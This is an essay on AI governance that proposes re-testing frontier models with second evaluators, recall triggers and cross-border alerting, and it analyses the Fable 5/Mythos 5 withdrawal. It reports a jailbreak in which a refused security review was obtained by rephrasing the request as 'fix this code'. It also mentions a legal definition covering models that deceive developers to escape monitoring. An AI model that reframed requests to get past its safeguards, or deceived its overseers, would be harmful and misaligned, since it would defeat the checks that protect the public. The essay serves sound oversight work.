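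Regulators could give the same set of flawed and harmless models to every evaluator they use and record which flaws each one misses. This would measure how often two evaluators miss the same flaw, at least for the kinds of flaw in the set. Regulators would have to keep the set secret and change it regularly.

### Thalidomide and the cost of waiting

The FDA's handling of thalidomide is the classic case of a regulator that did not follow others. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in dozens of other countries. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, judged the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. The FDA had still not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. About 10,000 children worldwide were born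 with these defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. Some American children were also harmed, partly because the company had given doctors samples for trials.

Kelsey reviewed the company's evidence without re-testing the drug, and she would not accept sales in other countries as a substitute for that evidence. This is the least expensive of the four checks. It worked because the weakness was visible in the file and because the review took time. Americans were spared largely because people elsewhere had already taken the drug, so the evidence would have come later if every country had waited for another to go first.

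Separate review also delays good medicines. British doctors could prescribe the heart drug propranolol for angina in the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve that use until 1973. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found many such delays, which became known as the "drug lag". Patients who suffer because a useful drug arrives late are much harder to identify than the victims of a dangerous one, so the thalidomide case on its own makes caution look less harmful than it is.

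Waiting would protect a country less from a dangerous AI model than it did from thalidomide, because attackers abroad could still use the model against that country.

### A scheme for re-testing frontier models

If six leading developers each released a new model about every two months, the current average, evaluators would have 36 models a year to assess. Re-testing each one for four weeks would take 144 team-weeks, which is more work than three full-time teams could do in a year. Re-testing 12 of them would take 48 team-weeks, or slightly more than one team's working year.

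Regulators could choose six of the 12 by risk, favouring models whose results came close to a danger threshold, models with a major new ability, and models that the first evaluator had little time or access to study. They should also favour findings that many countries rely on, because an error there would do the most damage. They would draw the other six at random from the remaining 30, so that no developer or evaluator could be sure of avoiding a re-test. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar mix of random and high-risk cases, along with credible complaints, for reviewing evaluators' work.

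For the models chosen by risk, the re-test would overlap with the first evaluation:

1. During the last two weeks of the first evaluation, the second body searches the model by its own methods, without seeing any results.
2. It then receives the first evaluator's logs, reads a sample of the transcripts and reruns some of the tests.
3. The two bodies compare their lists of flaws and try to reproduce each other's findings.

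If the last two steps took two weeks, the release would be delayed by two weeks instead of four. That is still a quarter of the usual gap between releases, so developers would object. Regulators could reserve this delay for the six riskiest models and re-test the randomly chosen ones after release. Those would be on sale for about a month before the result arrived, but the second body could test exactly what customers get, possibly without the developer knowing if it used an ordinary account. If a model failed, the rules for recall would determine what happens to its existing clearances.

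Money for re-testing should come from a reserve that nobody can withhold to avoid embarrassment. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of their common fund for replication, re-testing and responses to incidents. Documented risks and evidence would trigger the spending, and neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto it. If a re-test costs as much as a first evaluation, 12 re-tests on top of 36 evaluations would take a quarter of the total budget. Kalkar and colleagues would also make an evaluator pay for further analysis if a review found its conclusions unsupported. That is fair for careless work, but charging evaluators for honest mistakes would discourage them from sharing the logs that reveal those mistakes.

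Secure access for the second body is harder to arrange. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can do only black-box testing. At the middle level, it sees some internal data and may be able to retrain the model. At the highest, it sees everything, including the model's files and training data. The risks include stolen models, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access it needs, for a limited time.

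Under that principle, many re-tests would need only the lowest level of access, which adds little risk because customers already have similar access. Deeper re-tests could be done on the developer's premises, with passwords that expire when the work ends. The developer would also have to keep an unchanged copy of the tested version, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a different result came from a better test or a different model. The law should let the regulator choose the second body, because none of these measures help if the developer can turn it away.

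The scheme's value depends on how common serious flaws are. Suppose one model in 50 has one, the first evaluator misses 18 per cent of them, and a second evaluator catches half of those. First evaluators would then let a flawed model through about once in eight years, and 12 re-tests a year of models chosen at random would catch one about every 46 years. If half of new models had a serious flaw, the re-tests would catch one about every two years. Choosing models well according to risk would improve the odds in either case. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the UK institute had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports while testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which suggests that such flaws may not be rare.

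There may still be too few staff for even one extra team. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice on testing with limited resources, which is to decide first which results would change the decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they show something. A re-test could therefore be limited to the one or two claims on which a clearance depends. Light tests could miss the same flaws that the first evaluation missed, so the second body should try a different method, such as a few very long sessions, before it reruns anything.

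## Recall triggers

When a re-test finds a flaw that the first evaluator missed, clearances based on the first finding stay in force until someone reopens them. A *recall trigger* is an event, specified in advance, that reopens, suspends or withdraws those clearances. Without one, each regulator has to hear about the flaw, decide how serious it is and choose a response while the developer argues that nothing needs to change.

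### The parts of a trigger

Suppose that, three months after release in the five-country case, a security company discovers that the model's refusals stop working after many hours. How well the five regulators respond will depend largely on what they agreed beforehand.

A recall trigger needs a precise definition of the event that sets it off. "New safety concerns" is too vague, but an official can check whether a second body has reproduced a behaviour that the evaluator's finding ruled out. The trigger also needs a rule on who must report the event. The developer will often learn of a flaw first but has the most to lose by reporting it, so the duty should cover the evaluator too, and outsiders such as security companies should have somewhere to send their evidence.

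The report has to reach every regulator that relied on the finding, but nobody currently keeps a list of them. A simple register would help, with a numbered entry for each finding where regulators add their names when they use it, even informally. In this case the alert would reopen five clearances, and the clearances of any later model that the developer had sold as "similarly safe".

While they investigate, the regulators could limit sessions to two hours, the longest that the evaluator tested. Some customers would lose the long sessions they need, but the rest could keep using the model. The limit should expire on a fixed date unless a regulator renews it with written reasons. To close the matter, a different evaluator would test the repair in long sessions and send the result to the same five regulators.

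### Three kinds of event

| | Flaw in the model | Material change to the model | Failure of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The model's refusals stop working on the third day | The developer adds a web browser or removes a filter | A planted flaw shows that the evaluator's method has a blind spot |
| Who reports | Developer, evaluator or outside researcher | Developer, before the change | Evaluator, re-tester or licensing body |
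| Clearances to reopen | Those for this model and for successors compared with it | Those that would cover the new version | Those that depended on the same method, and sometimes all |
| In the meantime | Limits that match the danger | The old version stays on sale | Models usually stay on sale during re-testing |
| How it closes | A second body confirms the repair | An evaluator tests what changed | Other evaluators replace or confirm the affected findings |

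The response to a flaw should depend on its severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for scoring a *jailbreak*, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort those attacks need, and how easily other people could find it. The criteria are sensible, but a developer benefits if most jailbreaks score as minor, so someone other than the developer should score them.

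A material change is easier to detect because the developer makes it deliberately, but deciding which changes count is harder. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a new transparency report before a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial. A regulator could instead list changes that always count, such as new tools, longer memory or weaker safeguards.

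An evaluator's failure can affect every model it has ever assessed, so regulators need a way to decide how far one mistake should spread.

### How one miss changes trust in an evaluator

A regulator can describe its trust in an evaluator with a Beta distribution, which combines an estimate of the miss probability with the amount of evidence behind it. Beta(*a*, *b*) works roughly like a record of *a* misses and *b* catches, and its average is:

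**a ÷ (a + b)**

Suppose the regulator starts with Beta(1, 19), an expected miss rate of 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. Four re-tests then each find a serious flaw, three of which the evaluator had reported. Adding one miss and three catches gives Beta(2, 22), which raises the expected miss rate to 2 in 24, or 8.3 per cent. The chance that the evaluator misses more than a tenth of serious flaws rises from 14 to 32 per cent. Re-tests that find nothing are not counted, because there may have been nothing to miss.

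How far the estimate moves depends on how much evidence supported the original 5 per cent. If that evidence was equivalent to only two earlier cases, the same four re-tests would raise the estimate to 18 per cent, compared with only 5.4 per cent if it was equivalent to 200. Few evaluators of frontier models have a long record of confirmed catches, so a regulator should probably revise its estimate a lot after an early miss.

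Regulators should interpret misses revealed by accidents more carefully than misses found in planned re-tests, because accidents can reveal the flaws an evaluator missed but not the ones it caught before release. A regulator that counted only accidents would eventually distrust every evaluator, especially those that do the most evaluations.

The calculation also ignores the cause of the miss. If a tired analyst misread one log, the evaluator's other findings are hardly in doubt. But suppose the evaluator missed the flaw because its test sessions lasted only two hours. If 20 per cent of serious flaws appear only in longer sessions, the evaluator has been missing at least that share all along, and every finding based on short sessions has the same gap. The regulator should therefore look for the cause before relying on the 8.3 per cent figure.

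### When to reopen all of an evaluator's clearances

When the evaluator misses a problem and the cause is known, regulators should immediately reopen every finding that the same cause could have affected. Reopening the other findings is harder to justify because it means paying for re-tests, even if the models stay on sale in the meantime.

Suppose again that one model in 50 has a serious flaw and that a re-test catches half of the flaws the first evaluator missed. If the evaluator's miss rate is *m*, re-testing the models the evaluator cleared will find a missed flaw in about 0.02 × *m* × 0.5 = 0.01*m* of them. If each re-test costs $1 million and each missed flaw would cause $1 billion of damage, re-testing every cleared model is worth the money once *m* exceeds 10 per cent.

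With that threshold, one miss in four would not reopen all the evaluator's clearances, because the estimate of 8.3 per cent is too low. If the evaluator also missed the next flaw, the estimate would rise to 3 in 25, or 12 per cent, and they would all reopen. An evaluator that really misses 5 per cent of flaws would have about a 7 per cent chance of crossing the threshold during its first nine flawed models, compared with 98 per cent for one that misses half.

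The 10 per cent threshold is only as reliable as the guess about damage. If only one missed flaw in ten led to a disaster of the assumed size, reopening everything would never pay for itself. If the average damage were $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Regulators would have to choose a figure largely by judgement, but they should do so before a miss, when nobody knows which evaluator or developer the figure will hurt.

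They would also need to set priorities, because three full-time teams could not re-test even 40 findings in a year. The most widely used models should come first, and models no longer sold can wait unless a successor's clearance depends on them.

A strict threshold for recalls gives evaluators a reason to hide their mistakes. A regulator could waive penalties for mistakes that evaluators self-report, but still reopen the affected clearances.

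### How aviation and the EU spread a warning

Under international aviation rules, when a country first registers an aircraft of a particular type, it must tell the country responsible for the design. The country of design then knows whom to warn when it issues an *airworthiness directive*, a mandatory order to inspect or repair an aircraft or change how crews operate it. Each recipient must either adopt the directive or assess the information and take its own action. Countries that issue their own directives for a foreign-designed aircraft must send them to the country of design.

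Relying on the home regulator to trigger a recall works quickly when that regulator sees the danger, but less well when it is slow. For example, foreign authorities grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

The EU AI Act's safeguard procedure lets any member state act before the others. A national authority that finds an AI system dangerous can order the company to correct or withdraw it. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict the system at home and must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the law treats the restriction as justified and the other member states must act too. If one objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months of the original notice.

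The duty to respond is valuable, since most European countries did little for more than a year and a half after France's warning about PIP implants in March 2010. But three to six months is a long time for a frontier model, which its developer may have replaced by then. Also, the procedure covers AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, while the Commission itself supervises the general-purpose models they are built on.

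### What AI laws provide

American laws and proposals set short deadlines for reporting a *critical safety incident*:

| Law | Normal deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A designated state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Great American AI Act draft | 15 days | CAISI |

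All four shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, the 24-hour report goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, which may be the police. Illinois Senate Democrats list the two recipients in Illinois.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. California's definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases such a risk. Only the deception category can apply before anyone gets hurt. If a researcher finds that a model's refusals stop working on the third day, the developer has no incident to report. An evaluator that discovers its own mistake doesn't have to report it either,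 because the duty falls on developers.

Of the four, only the federal draft would reliably spread a report to other jurisdictions. Any state attorney general could opt to receive the incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. California may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to. New York may send one to "other governmental entities", as the insurance and risk publisher IRMI puts it, and that might include a foreign regulator. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A regulator in Canada could therefore wait a year to learn of an incident, without being told which model was involved.

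California's transparency reports on modified models are public, so they reach everyone, although they reopen nothing.

The draft federal act would also let CAISI revoke an IVO's licence over unsafe models, a material failure of independence, obsolete methods or non-compliance. But revoking a licence mainly prevents future mistakes. Rep. Trahan's office lists no duty to re-examine what the IVO has already approved or to warn other governments that used its work. Adding such a duty would probably protect the public more than revocation.

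The European Commission has the strongest formal power over the models themselves. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Its enforcement powers have applied since August 2026. A withdrawal would cover all 27 member states at once, but there seems to be no duty to notify regulators elsewhere.

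### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States had no recall law for AI models in June 2026, but it forced one of the largest withdrawals so far. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. American and British government evaluators had tested Fable's safeguards before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

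The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. CEPA reports that Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code".

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. It also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but outsiders could check its comparison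 with other models.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that it expected narrow ones to exist. If Amazon's evidence showed only a narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic says, it did not contradict the testers' finding. A recall trigger tied to what that finding had ruled out would therefore not have fired.

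The legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, although the order covered nearly all foreigners. Users of a hosted model get answers without receiving the model, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible for the model's files and perhaps for some dangerous answers, but much less clear for all foreign access. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

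Foreign governments lost access to Mythos without any process of their own. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allies were already using the model to look for weaknesses in critical systems. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as confirming some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". France later cited the case when it announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware.

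The letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the security concern, so a foreign regulator could not have used it to judge the danger. An airworthiness directive would have described the fault. Britain's institute had tested the same safeguards and might have been able to check Amazon's evidence quickly.

The case shows that switching off a hosted model is much faster than deciding whether to switch it back on. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models within hours. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic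 dealt with their security concerns, but there was no published test for deciding when it had done so.

A short suspension would have been easier to defend, since officials could not have known on the first evening how far the technique went. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an agency that would check such a claim within 72 hours and publish written findings within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, while a more serious one could justify limiting access. Any order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Checking one claim in 72 hours seems feasible if the agency has already tested the model, though a flaw that appears only on the third day would leave no time to assess it.

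The order also affected later releases. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a wider launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The government has still not published its framework for reviewing models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether that framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, other countries may have to rely on an American finding they cannot re-test, and on the US to decide when to withdraw it.

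### What a recall cannot do

No regulator can recall a model whose files are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. Cloud companies could still stop hosting it, which would deter casual users, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power could keep running it. Regulators should therefore do more of their checking before such a release and rely less on recall afterwards.

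Sudden withdrawal also harms people who depend on a model, much as sudden downgrades forced investors to sell in 2008. Legion told the court that losing Fable could put it out of business. A recall can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the June restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Defenders had lost a tool for repairing software, while attackers could still use other models.

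Regulators could reduce the disruption from a recall by letting hospitals, power companies and security teams keep supervised access during an investigation, or by requiring them to have a second model ready. Neither would suit every case. If the model is misbehaving inside a hospital's systems, the hospital needs to disconnect it first.

False alarms spread through the same channels as real ones. Suppose each of five regulators has a 2 per cent chance per year of wrongly suspending a particular model. If every suspension binds all five, each country's yearly chance of losing the model by mistake rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. Developers would have good reason to oppose the arrangement, and a regulator might hesitate to report a real danger because of the disruption it would cause abroad.

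Regulators could reduce this risk by sharing every alert automatically but leaving each country to decide whether to suspend the model. For the most serious dangers, such as a working method for making a biological weapon, one regulator's suspension could bind the others for 72 hours. That regulator would have to send the others its evidence within that time, and the suspension would lapse in any country whose regulator did not renew it.
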